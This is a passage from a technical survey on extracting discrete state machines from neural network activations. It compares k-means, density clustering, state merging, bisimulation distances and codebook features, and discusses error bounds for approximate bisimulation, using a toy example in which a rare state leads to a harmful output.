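The clerk's probabilities are a *belief state*, a distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers trained only to predict the next token compute something similar. One process they used, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number final vector to the correct belief, and the fractal appeared in the map's output. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

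K-means would divide this fractal into as many clusters as the researcher asked for, regardless of how many states the network has.

Their other process, RRXOR, produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. It has only 36 belief states, so an exact finite grouping exists. But many of these states predict the same next token, and the network can discard the distinctions between them before the final layer. All layers joined together represented the beliefs well, but no single layer did. A researcher who clustered only the final layer would probably merge states that predict different later tokens.

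These systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The experiments also show that the information is present but do not show that the network uses it. In 2025, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* reported similar geometry in transformers and LSTMs, for processes whose most compact description uses mathematics from quantum theory. The activations fitted that description better than they fitted a finite-order Markov approximation, which uses only a limited number of recent tokens. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention changes the ideal updating rule, so the geometry inside a network may differ from the geometry the ideal rule gives.

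In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Representing the processes jointly takes 242 dimensions, while representing them separately takes 10 in total. The networks used about 10, with each process in its own perpendicular set of directions. If each process needs four groups, clustering the whole vector takes 4⁵ = 1,024 groups, while clustering the five parts separately takes 20 in total. Splitting the state this way loses nothing as long as the processes are independent given the tokens. Early in training, the networks also tended to represent the processes separately when they were not independent, even though this made predictions worse.

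The evidence for natural language is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight values pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The values were arranged in a ring, and the variable could move only between neighbours. In a new 110-million-parameter model trained on this text, the best layer explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's belief. A control model trained on text where the variable could jump to any value explained 41% on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current value, and only a little from learning which values tend to follow which.

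Jerpelea also found that the arrangement of group centres can be misleading. The average activations for the eight values formed a ring, but this could be because activations just after a switch still carried traces of the neighbouring value. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation, though a fainter ring in the correct order remained in other directions. K-means centres are also averages, so they can mislead in the same way.

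Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B, without knowing what its hidden variables might be. For five of 13 candidate sets of features, the set's joint geometry predicted the next token better than the best single feature in at least one version of the test. None of three randomly assembled sets passed. Only one of the five also had support from an experiment that changed the activations, and its score of 0.419 was not far above the best random set's 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

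### Continuous dynamics behind discrete outputs

A network can also imitate a machine with discrete states without having a separate cluster for each state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. Without input, every trajectory settled at the same point, rather than at a different point for each hidden state.

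With noise, the internal state moved around a closed loop. It lingered in slow regions, each favouring a different output, and crossed quickly between them. In a network trained on two hidden states, two sets of three neurons triggered the crossings. When Torre and colleagues silenced these neurons, the state stayed in its current region.

For hidden states arranged in a chain, increasing the number of states from two to five did not add slow regions. The network produced the finer differences in output by changing how its output weights lined up with the loop. Counting clusters would therefore have found too few states.

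The slow regions may also make poor groups. Torre and colleagues measured the average number of steps before the most likely output changed. This was more than eight from inside a slow region, two to eight from the zone at its exit, and fewer than two during a crossing. Grouping states by most likely output puts a state deep inside the region together with one that is about to leave, although their chances of leaving differ. Separate groups for the exit zones and crossings would reduce this error.

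### Structure that belongs to the data

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objects more generally that methods that look only at activations may find "features of the activations", which describe the statistical pattern of the recorded vectors, instead of "features of the model", which the network's own computations use. In the discussion of that piece, one reader gives the example of data that lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer that only rotates the plane. An analysis of the activations would divide the curve into meaningful-looking parts, but the layer treats every point the same way.

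Another example concerns shapes that are red or blue and square or circular. The same activations are compatible with four combined features, such as "red square", and with separate features for colour and shape. One layer's activations alone can't show which set of features the rest of the network uses.

Some readers replied that a researcher can change a feature and see whether the output changes, or use methods that account for the effect on the output. The post's defenders answered that this concedes the point, because the researcher is then using information about the computation as well as the activations. Others argued that one layer is still a good place to start, and the authors agreed that their argument is not conclusive.

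For small machines, the objection applies most clearly to the transitions. If the groups mainly reflect the current token, the transitions between them will follow the patterns in the text, even if the network has learned nothing. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) found that an untrained transformer gave nearly the same transitions as a trained one when the tokens clearly revealed the hidden state. Running an untrained copy on the same text is therefore a useful control. Counting transitions separately for each input token also helps, because the counts then describe how the network responds to a token rather than how often that token occurs.

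### What reasoning graphs group

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of working before they answer. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, turn this working into graphs. They treat each line as a step and average the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer, by default 90% of the way through the network. They then sort the resulting vectors, one per step, into 200 groups with k-means and draw an arrow from each step's group to the next step's group.

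On mathematics problems, the graphs of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had about five cycles per problem. These graphs had more cycles than the base model's and spread over greater distances. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the cycles correspond to the model rechecking its work, and some groups do contain steps that begin with "Wait".

The averaged vector omits the other layers and the stored keys and values, so it is not a complete state, and the network does not use it to compute the next token. Averaging also loses information. If a neuron takes the values 0 and 2 on the two tokens of one step, and 1 and 1 on the two tokens of another, both averages are 1. One of the published groups contains both "10 × 30 = 300" and a line that multiplies 120 by 1.157625. Both are multiplications, but they come from different problems and will lead to different next steps.

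A cycle in such a graph therefore means that the model has written a similar kind of step again, not that it has returned to an earlier state. Until the context is full, every new token adds to the store, so the complete state never repeats. Longer answers also give more chances to revisit one of the 200 groups, which may explain part of the difference between the models. More cycles did not always mean better reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model had a cycle in every graph, which Minegishi and colleagues attribute partly to its switching back and forth between languages. The graphs can still help compare models, but they do not show the mechanism that produces the next step.

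Other papers group different things. *Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (2024), which the reasoning graphs build on, averages the last hidden state over the whole text so far. After 999 tokens, the next one has a weight of only one thousandth, so even a decisive token may barely move the average. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) groups the written steps, so it doesn't have to choose a hidden state, but it describes only the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to using a complete state. It takes all of the computation on the text so far that can affect later tokens, and trains a separate network to compress it into a limited set of codes. If two situations with different futures then receive the same code, the compression is at fault, not the choice of what to record.

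## Forming the groups: k-means and its alternatives

Even if the recorded vector holds everything the network will use later, the researcher still has to decide which vectors belong together. The usual tool is k-means, which is fast and easy to run but does not use the network's behaviour to form the groups. Other methods do, but they need more information about the network.

### What k-means minimises

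Suppose a researcher has recorded n internal states and wants k groups. K-means looks for the groups that minimise

J = (1/n) × Σⱼ Σ ‖h − mⱼ‖²

where the inner sum runs over the states h in group j, and mⱼ is the group's centre, the mean of its members. J is the average squared distance from a state to the centre of its group. The standard algorithm places k centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats the last two steps until no state changes group. The result depends on where the centres start. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, therefore used a variant called k-means++, which chooses the starting centres more carefully.

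J does not depend on a state's output or on which state follows it. If the researcher shuffled the recorded states and deleted every output and label, k-means would return the same groups. The researcher uses behaviour only afterwards, when counting transitions between the fixed groups. This is still current practice. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, for example, sorts one layer's activations into four groups with k-means and uses the true hidden states only to name the groups.

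Hou and Zhou also tried to account for time. Their k-means-x adds one extra number to each state for every recorded sequence. For the jth state of sequence i, the ith of these numbers is j and the rest are 0. This pulls together states that follow one another in a sequence, but it pushes different sequences apart. If two identical internal states are each the tenth in a different sequence, the squared distance between them becomes 10² + 10² = 200. A state's group then depends on which sequence it came from, so k-means-x does not produce an abstraction map.

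### The five-state example with k = 4

In the five-state example, each state counts towards J in proportion to its long-run share of steps. If two states with shares p and q lie a distance d apart, putting them in one group adds

pq / (p + q) × d²

to J. With five states and four groups, exactly one pair has to share a group, so k-means merges the cheapest pair.

| Pair | Squared distance | Cost of merging |
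|---|---|---|
| A and D | 1 | 0.001 |
| D and F | 20 | 0.010 |
| B2 and F | 13 | 0.013 |
| D and either B1 or B2 | 17 | 0.017 |
| F and either A or B1 | 29 | 0.029 |
| B1 and B2 | 4 | 0.499 |
| A and B1 | 16 | 2.66 |
| A and B2 | 20 | 3.33 |

K-means therefore returns {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F}. The coarsest bisimulation also has four groups, {A}, {B1, B2}, {D}, {F}, but its value on the k-means objective is about 500 times as high. More data or a better search for the minimum only makes k-means more certain to return the wrong groups.

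Merging A with D has the same effect as recording only the first neuron. The abstract model gives both states a 0.002 chance of moving to F. The network always passes through D before the harmful output, and a monitor could watch for D. An auditor using the abstract model would instead conclude that the harmful output occurs at random from the network's most common state.

Two separate faults produce this result. One is that the distance between states here does not depend on the behaviour they lead to. D is one unit from A, and B1 is two units from B2. Giving all five states equal weight would not help, because merging A with D would still add less to the k-means objective (0.1) than merging B1 with B2 (0.4). Rescaling the neurons would not help either, because both pairs differ only in the second neuron, so any rescaling multiplies both increases by the same factor.

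J's other fault is that it averages over steps. D accounts for one step in a thousand, so misplacing it hardly changes the average. F is further from A than B1 is, yet merging F with A raises J only about one-ninetieth as much as merging B1 with A.

### When more groups help

With k = 5, every state in the example gets its own group, and partition refinement can then merge B1 with B2. It is usually better to ask for too many groups and then merge those that behave alike, because merging can repair a needless split but not a mixed group. Asking for too few groups makes the result worse. With k = 3, the grouping that minimises the clustering objective is {A, D}, {B1}, {B2, F}, so even the harmful state shares a group with another state.

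Extra groups help only if they separate states that behave differently. In the example each state is a single point, but real activations usually carry traces of earlier inputs, so suppose each state is a small Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in each direction. Cutting a cloud in half lowers its points' average squared distance to their group centre by 2σ²/π. A's cloud holds half of all steps, so cutting it lowers J by about 0.32σ², while separating D from A lowers J by only 0.001. Once σ exceeds about 0.056, k-means with k = 5 therefore cuts A's cloud in two and leaves D grouped with part of it. At σ = 0.1, the sixth, seventh and eighth groups also lower J more by splitting other clouds than by separating D from A.

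Density-based methods depend less on frequency. DBSCAN, the best known, finds points that have at least a minimum number of neighbours within a chosen radius, and joins dense regions that touch. With a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of five neighbours, it would keep A and D apart, provided the recordings contain D often enough. A run of 10,000 steps visits D about ten times, which is enough, but a run of 2,000 visits it only about twice, and DBSCAN would discard those visits as noise. DBSCAN also still relies on distance, and any radius large enough to join B1 with B2 also joins A with D.

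### How often clusters match the true states

The clustering hypothesis holds that a trained network's internal states form clusters of states with the same meaning. Muškardin and colleagues tested it on 59 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Five came from earlier work and 54 were random, with automata of up to 12 states. For each language they trained LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and two kinds of Elman network, in several sizes. Of 1,416 networks, they kept the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of test strings correctly.

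They knew the smallest automaton for each language, so they could run it alongside the network and note which automaton state went with each internal state. A good cluster contains internal states that all go with one automaton state. They measured departures from this with the *ambiguity* of a cluster,

amb(j) = −Σ p(q | j) × log p(q | j)

where p(q | j) is the share of cluster j that goes with automaton state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states. Ambiguity is 0 for a pure cluster and 1 for an even mixture of all the states. With four automaton states, a cluster that is 80% one state and 20% another scores 0.36. The score for a whole clustering is the average over clusters, weighted by size, and a clustering is perfect if it scores 0.

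The table gives the main results, with n as the number of states in the smallest automaton. Mean shift, another density-based method, moves its centres towards peaks in the density of points, and it finds more peaks with a smaller bandwidth. OPTICS is a version of DBSCAN that depends less on the radius.

| Method | Perfect clusterings, out of 1,350 | Mean ambiguity | Worst ambiguity | Mean number of groups |
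|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, k = n | 49 | 0.395 | 0.93 | 8.5 |
| k-means, k = 2n | 209 | 0.200 | 0.92 | 16 |
| k-means, k = 4n | 432 | 0.068 | 0.90 | 33 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 783 | 0.018 | 0.67 | 67 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 639 | 0.050 | 0.94 | 99 |
| OPTICS | 16 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 156 |
| mean shift, default bandwidth | 84 | 0.878 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| mean shift, one eighth of default | 1,331 | 0.005 | 0.91 | 391 |

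K-means produced a perfect clustering for fewer than 4% of networks when given as many clusters as the automaton has states, and for 58% when given eight times as many. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that networks often represent one automaton state with several clusters. The automata they extracted from perfect clusterings had redundant states, which a standard minimisation algorithm could merge to recover the true automaton.

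Mean shift has the best score in the table because it hardly groups the vectors. Muškardin and colleagues ran it on about 2,500 vectors per network, and it produced 391 groups on average and as many as 1,448. A method that gave every vector its own group would always score 0. The researchers acknowledge that this weakens their support for the hypothesis.

They also fitted logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries, using the true automaton states as labels. It separated the states perfectly in 1,235 networks, or 91%, including many where k-means failed. Someone auditing a network normally has no list of true states, so logistic regression is not an alternative to k-means. The result also covers only the vectors that the method learned from.

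GRUs gave the cleanest clusters and Elman networks with ReLU the least clean, possibly because ReLU activations have no upper limit. Among 278 GRUs whose states linear methods could separate perfectly, the highest ambiguity for k-means with k = 8n was only 0.034. Ambiguity also fell as accuracy rose during training. Muškardin and colleagues also wrote automata directly into networks' weights, added noise and retrained the networks. K-means with k = 8n was perfect for 90 of these 95 networks.

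They conclude that clusters mostly match automaton states if the method and its settings suit the network. But groupings of a reasonable size sometimes fail badly, so they write that "we cannot rely on the clustering hypothesis alone in safety-critical applications", and give autonomous driving as an example.

In the five-state example, if the coarsest bisimulation is taken as the truth, the grouping {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F} has a weighted ambiguity of only 0.005, well below the 0.018 that k-means averaged at k = 8n. Like J, this measure weights errors by frequency, so a grouping can have a low score even when one of its groups conceals the only path to harm. Setting k = 8n also requires the researcher to know n.

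The automaton for a language may not be the right standard for a network that has learned the language imperfectly. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained networks on about 500 languages and looked for a function that maps a network's internal state to a state of the language's smallest automaton. Accuracy was generally not very high, and nonlinear functions did no better than linear ones. Accuracy improved when they merged a few automaton states into "superstates". In one case, the network seemed to treat two stages of a pattern as the same because both accepted the same digits. They trained on 1,000 strings per language. Muškardin and colleagues used 50,000 and required perfect validation accuracy, which may explain why they found cleaner states. If a network has merged two states, a faithful account of it should merge them too, even though the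 language's automaton keeps them separate.

### Correcting clusters with transitions

One repair is to run k-means and then split any group whose members disagree about what comes next. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, used it to build transducers, which are automata that turn one string into another, for tasks such as inflecting words. Their procedure has four main steps:

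1. Train an Elman network to predict each output symbol from its internal state and the next input, with a penalty that encourages it to settle into stable states.
2. Run k-means on the internal states.
3. If members of a group respond to the same input with different outputs or move to different groups, train a classifier to separate them, and check again the groups that lead there.
4. Merge states that no future input can distinguish.

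DBSCAN and OPTICS offered no clear benefit over k-means in the second step. On Akan, the resulting machine inflected 97.5% of unseen words correctly, compared with 53.3% and 61.5% for two classical algorithms and 100% for a machine that linguistics students wrote by hand. On Swahili, it inflected 52.6% correctly, slightly below both classical algorithms.

The splitting step would separate D from A, since D moves to F on inputs that take A elsewhere. But Ginn and colleagues split a group only if each conflicting transition occurs more often than a set threshold, and they delete rarer transitions as noise. In 10,000 steps of the five-state example, the network visits D about ten times, so a threshold of 20 would delete the only path to F. For strings in the training data, they also label transitions with the correct output instead of the network's own. This makes their method, like Omlin and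 Giles's automata, better suited to finding the correct rule than to auditing the network.

State merging instead starts with too many states and joins them. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, run the network on a sample of strings and build a tree with one state for every prefix, so that "ab" and "abb" each have their own. Each state records whether the network accepts the prefix and the network's internal state after processing it. They merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and the cosine similarity of the internal states, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, exceeds a threshold of 1 − κ. Standard minimisation then removes redundant states.

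They tested this on the seven Tomita languages, a common benchmark of simple rules over two letters. With 300 strings and κ = 0.01, the method recovered the correct automaton for six of them, as did k-means with 20 clusters. The seventh language consists of strings made up of a run of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any run may be empty. For this language, the merged automata agreed with the network on 99.62% of test strings on average, compared with 57.35% for k-means, which is close to chance.

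The method has a partial justification. In a tanh network with very large weights, every activation is close to −1 or 1, so only finitely many states are possible. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two states that pass the similarity test correspond to the same one of these idealised states if

√κ < √2 × (1/√d − ε)

where d is the number of neurons and ε is the largest distance between a state and its idealised version, after scaling both to length 1. For the 100 neurons they used and κ = 0.01, ε must be below about 0.029. They did not find it necessary to check this in their experiments. Training a network beyond the point of perfect accuracy made extraction easier, which they suggest may be because its activations moved closer to the limits.

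Comparing verdicts gives only limited protection against merging states that behave differently, because the test checks the current verdict and not what follows. For the language ab, abab and so on, setting κ = 0.5 produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. In the five-state example, A and D both output a, so only the similarity threshold separates them. The threshold would have to use ordinary distance, because A lies at the origin, where cosine similarity is undefined. With a strict threshold, D stays separate and minimisation merges B1 with B2, which gives the right groups.

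State merging doesn't need the number of states in advance, but the tree grows with every new prefix. The growth is manageable with a two-letter alphabet, but with a language model's vocabulary, almost every long prefix in the sample would be new. Merrill and Tsilivis leave larger alphabets to future work.

### Clustering on a behavioural distance

A more direct remedy is to replace the distance. In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup proposed bisimulation distances in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* and suggested using them to group states. For a Markov chain with rewards, one such distance is

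d(s, s′) = |R(s) − R(s′)| + γ × W(s, s′)

where W is the average distance between the next states of s and s′, after pairing them up as favourably as their probabilities allow. The definition refers to itself, so a program starts with all distances at 0 and repeats the calculation until they settle. With actions, it takes the largest value over all actions.

Suppose F has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, with γ = 0.9. Then B1 and B2 are at distance 0, while A and D are 0.90 apart. A is only 0.016 from B1, because both are equally far from harm. If the machine must also distinguish the outputs a and b, the researcher has to include the outputs in the distance or group only states with the same output.

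*Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) describes a simple greedy procedure for forming groups from the distances. It counts how many states lie within ε of each state, takes the state with the most neighbours, groups it with every unassigned state within ε, and repeats with the rest. Every member, however rare, is then within ε of the state chosen for its group. With ε = 0.1 and the distances above, the groups are {A, B1, B2}, {D} and {F}.

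The rule for adding a state to a group affects how similar the group's members are. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested a rule that adds a state if it is within ε of at least one member. Such a group can grow into a chain whose ends are far apart.

Computing the distances takes more computation than any other step. Ten thousand recorded states form about 50 million pairs, and each pair requires solving a separate matching problem in every round. In the 2012 experiments, the exact calculation did not finish for the two larger environments. An estimate from sampled transitions gave groups of almost the same quality using far less time and memory, whereas total variation distance took little computation but gave poor groups.

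Another option is to train a network to estimate the distance, as Castro did for deterministic environments in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). In a continuous version of a 31-cell grid, Castro sampled 100 points per cell and built clusters whose members all lay within a set distance of each other. One cluster contained points near the goals, and another matched the single hallway cell. With a learned distance, the guarantee on group size applies only to the estimate, so an error in the estimate can still put A and D together.

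### Learning the groups and their transitions together

Instead of computing distances between pairs, Biza, Platt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference*, train a model that finds groups and transitions at the same time. An encoder q turns each state s into a short vector z. A linear function predicts from z the value y of an action a. A hidden Markov model with K hidden states describes how the short vectors should cluster and how the clusters should follow one another under each action. Training maximises the average of

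log p(y | z, a) − β × log [ q(z | s) × q(z′ | s′) / p(z, z′ | a) ]

where s′ is the next state and z′ is its vector. The first term rewards accurate predictions of value. The second penalises vectors that do not fit the K clusters and their transitions, and β sets the balance. Afterwards, the clusters are the groups and the hidden Markov model supplies the transitions. For a recurrent network, input symbols would again take the place of actions, and y could be the expected harm.

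Biza and colleagues prove that every best solution is a bisimulation when transitions are deterministic, K is large enough, and every state's vector lies exactly at a cluster centre. A trained encoder may not meet these idealised conditions or reach a best solution.

Their experiments compared the full model with one that clusters the vectors but ignores transitions. They measured purity, the share of states whose true class is the most common one in their group. In most of the small block-stacking tasks, the simpler model was slightly better, with purities near 100% against about 97%. In the hardest task, with three objects of various shapes on a four-by-four grid, the simpler model's purity fell to 67%, while the full model's was 91%. That task needs at least 936 groups and the model had 1,000, so it had few to spare. Longer tasks were harder, and on simplified Atari games, planning with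 the learned machine was useful in only one game of four.

The method needs a choice of K and a value for every state and action. Biza and colleagues took these values from a separately trained network. They found that predicting immediate rewards instead of values tended to collapse all the states into one group. Purity is also an average over states, weighted in the example by how often the network visits them. The k-means grouping that hides D has a purity of 99.9%.

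### Soft abstractions by rate-distortion

Rosas starts from a behavioural distance but lets a state belong to several groups with different probabilities. Leaving out the compression of actions, which Rosas also treats, the method minimises

I(group; state) + β × (average distance from a state to its group's representative)

The first term is the mutual information, which measures how much the group reveals about the state. A small β favours a few coarse groups and a large β favours many fine ones. For a given β, the algorithm repeats three steps:

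1. Calculate each group's share of all states, using the current assignments.
2. Reassign each state, giving every group a probability proportional to its share × exp(−β × distance to its representative).
3. Choose as each group's new representative the state with the smallest average distance to its members.

As β grows with the number of groups fixed, the assignment of states to groups becomes definite and the method approaches k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses actual states as centres. Rosas recommends this limit when a person has to interpret the groups.

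A behavioural distance removes only one of the two faults of k-means. With the distances above, which count only harm, k-medoids with four groups finds {A}, {B1, B2}, {D}, {F}, and the weighted distance it minimises is zero. With three groups, merging A with D adds only 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009 to that total, while merging A with B1 and B2 adds about 0.008 because those states are so common. K-medoids therefore merges D into A's group, whereas the greedy procedure with ε = 0.1 also produced three groups but kept D separate. Soft assignments have the same bias against rare states. Starting from the four correct groups, step 2 gives D more than an even chance of staying in its own group only if β exceeds about 7.6.

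Rosas proves that the worst error is at most the average error divided by the share of the rarest state. Here the average error is only 0.0009, but the rarest state's share is 0.001, so the bound is 0.9, which is the actual distance between D and A. The researcher can choose the weights, however, and Rosas used equal ones in the experiments. With equal weights and three groups, merging A with D gives an error of 0.18, while merging A with B1 and B2 gives only 0.003, so D stays in its own group.

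In three small control problems, the method found optimal policies while keeping between 13% and 32% of the effective number of state-action pairs. Ordinary state bisimulation could not reduce any of the three problems. But Rosas assumed that all transition probabilities were known, and the largest problem had about 3,000 state-action pairs. A researcher with recorded activations would first have to estimate the transitions and distances.

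### Training discrete states into the network

Another option is to change the network so that its states are discrete from the start. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) take a trained transformer and insert a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, after each attention head, each feedforward block, or both. Each codebook replaces the current activation with the sum of the k codes most similar to it by cosine similarity. Here k is the number of active codes, not the number of groups. They then train the network further on its original task, with an added penalty that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Choosing codes is a discontinuous step that ordinary training cannot handle, so they update only the chosen codes.

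They tested this on sequences from a machine with 100 states, each with ten equally likely successors. The original network produced valid transitions 96.8% of the time. With a single active code after every attention head, the figure was 96.4%. With a single active code after the feedforward blocks as well, it dropped to 63.7%, and restoring it to 95.8% took 128 active codes.

The codes in the 63.7% network were easy to interpret. Codes for individual states identified them with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the feedforward codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions shifted to match the new state. This is good evidence that the codes play a causal role in this network, but it makes far more invalid transitions than the original network.

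Performance also dropped noticeably on ordinary language. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, using eight active codes per attention head lowered next-word accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an unmodified model with 160 million parameters. More active codes recover some of the loss but multiply the possible states. Four active codes from a list of 2,000 allow about 660 billion combinations at a single codebook. The codebooks don't make the whole state discrete, because each layer adds its codes to a residual stream that remains continuous.

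The resulting explanation applies to the modified network, so it is most useful if that is the network people will use. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for small recurrent controllers. It obtains finite machines either by grouping nearby internal states or by gradually making the transitions more deterministic during training. Its equivalence proofs cover the extracted machines and apply to the neural controllers only under further conditions.

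### The methods compared

The last column shows whether each method puts D and A in separate groups in the five-state example. The entries for the behavioural distance and rate-distortion use the distances above, which count only harm.

| Method | Objective or rule | What it needs | Main cost | Does D stay apart from A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Smallest average squared distance to group centres | Recorded states and k | Low | Not at k = 4; at k = 5 only if the clouds are tight |
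| Density-based clustering | Join dense regions that touch | Recorded states and a radius or bandwidth | Low to moderate; may produce hundreds of groups | Yes, with a small radius and enough visits to D |
| k-means with splitting (Ginn and colleagues) | Split groups whose transitions conflict | Inputs, outputs, k and a threshold | Moderate; many settings to tune | Yes, if visits to D exceed the threshold |
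| State merging (Merrill and Tsilivis) | Merge prefixes with the same verdict and similar states | The network's verdict on every prefix, and κ | Grows with the number of prefixes | Yes, if the similarity test is strict |
| Greedy grouping on a behavioural distance | Keep every member within ε of a chosen state | Rewards or labels, transitions, and ε | A matching problem for every pair | Yes, for any ε below 0.90 |
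| Variational abstraction (Biza and colleagues) | Predict values with K clusters and their transitions | Action values, transitions and K | Training a new model | No guarantee, since the objective is an average |
| Rate-distortion (Rosas) | Balance information kept against average behavioural distance | Transition probabilities, rewards, weights and β | All pairwise distances, then repeated updates | With definite groups: yes with four, but with three only if the weights favour rare states |
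| Codebook features (Tamkin and colleagues) | Original training loss with discrete codes | The weights, training data and number of codes | Further training and some loss of accuracy | No guarantee, and the answer concerns a modified network |

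## Bounding the error when grouped states are only similar

The greedy procedure with ε = 0.1 put A, B1 and B2 in one group, although A sometimes moves to D and the other two never do. The abstract model treats all three alike, so it will be slightly wrong about each. Several theorems from reinforcement learning bound the error of such a model. They are easy to misuse, because some of the bounds are larger than any possible error, and others concern a planner's choices rather than the model's accuracy.

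### Approximate bisimulation

For a Markov chain with rewards, a grouping is an *approximate bisimulation* with reward gap εᵣ and transition gap εₜ if any two states s and s′ in the same group have the same labels and satisfy

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ εᵣ  and  TV(s, s′) ≤ εₜ

where TV(s, s′) is the total variation distance between the two states' distributions over the next group. In a decision process, both conditions must hold for every action. If both gaps are zero, the grouping is an exact bisimulation.

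The abstract model gives each group the average reward and average transition probabilities of its members. A member is at most as far from this average as it is from the furthest other member. The *transition error* of a state, which is the gap between its own transition probabilities and those the abstract model gives its group, is therefore at most εₜ.

The rewards are still 1 for F and 0 for the other states, so the grouping {A, B1, B2}, {D}, {F} has a reward gap of 0. A moves to D with probability 0.002 and otherwise stays in its group, while B1 and B2 always stay, so the transition gap is 0.002.

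Most of the papers below measure the transition gap by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance used here. Their formulas therefore have εₜ/2 where this report has εₜ.

### How one-step errors add up

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Write V(s) for the true value of a state, V̂(φ(s)) for the value that the abstract model gives its group, and e for the largest difference between the two over all states. Each value is a reward plus γ times the average value one step later, so V(s) and V̂(φ(s)) can differ for three reasons:

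- The rewards differ by at most εᵣ.
- At the states that really come next, V and V̂ differ by at most e, which discounting reduces to γe.
- The abstract model sends at most εₜ of the probability to the wrong groups. A wrong group changes the value by at most 1/(1 − γ), which adds at most γεₜ/(1 − γ) after discounting.

So e ≤ εᵣ + γe + γεₜ/(1 − γ). Moving γe to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

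e ≤ [εᵣ + γεₜ/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

The term in square brackets is the most error that a single step can introduce. The next step can introduce the same amount discounted by γ, and the one after that by γ², so the total error is at most the bracketed term times 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The derivation also works for a planner that picks the best action at each step, because the maxima of two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between their matching entries.

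At least one published version of the bound, in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020), omits the outer factor and bounds the error in optimal action values by the expression in the square bracket alone. A two-state example shows that this is too small. Let each state always return to itself, with a reward of 0 in one and ε in the other, and put both in one group with equal weight. The rewards differ by ε, so εᵣ = ε, and both states stay in the group with certainty, so εₜ = 0. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0 and 10ε. The abstract model has a reward of ε/2 and therefore a value of 5ε. Its error is 5ε for both states, which exceeds the printed bound of ε but is within the bound of 10ε derived above.

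Zhang and colleagues cite Jiang's 2018 notes for the proof. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) includes the missing factor of 1/(1 − γ). One of its lemmas bounds the one-step error by the expression in the bracket, and another divides that error by 1 − γ to get the error in action values. The omission also affects the 2020 paper's bounds for transferring a policy to a new task and for learning from limited data. It makes the stated bounds ten times too small at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times too small at γ = 0.99.

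### When the bound becomes vacuous

With γ = 0.9 and no reward gap, the derived bound is 90εₜ. No value can exceed 10, so the bound is vacuous once εₜ reaches about 0.11.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the way the proof counts errors. It assumes that the model can misplace another εₜ of probability at every step. If εₜ is 0.5, the total after three steps is 1.5, which is more probability than there is. They count the probability that the model still has in the right place instead. At least a fraction 1 − εₜ of it survives each step, so at least (1 − εₜ)ⁿ survives n steps. Adding up the discounted steps gives

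e ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − εᵣ) / (1 − γ(1 − εₜ)).

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.9 and εᵣ = 0.

| Transition gap εₜ | Derived bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 90 | 9 |

The older bound is the linear approximation to the new one for small errors, so the two nearly agree in the top rows of the table.

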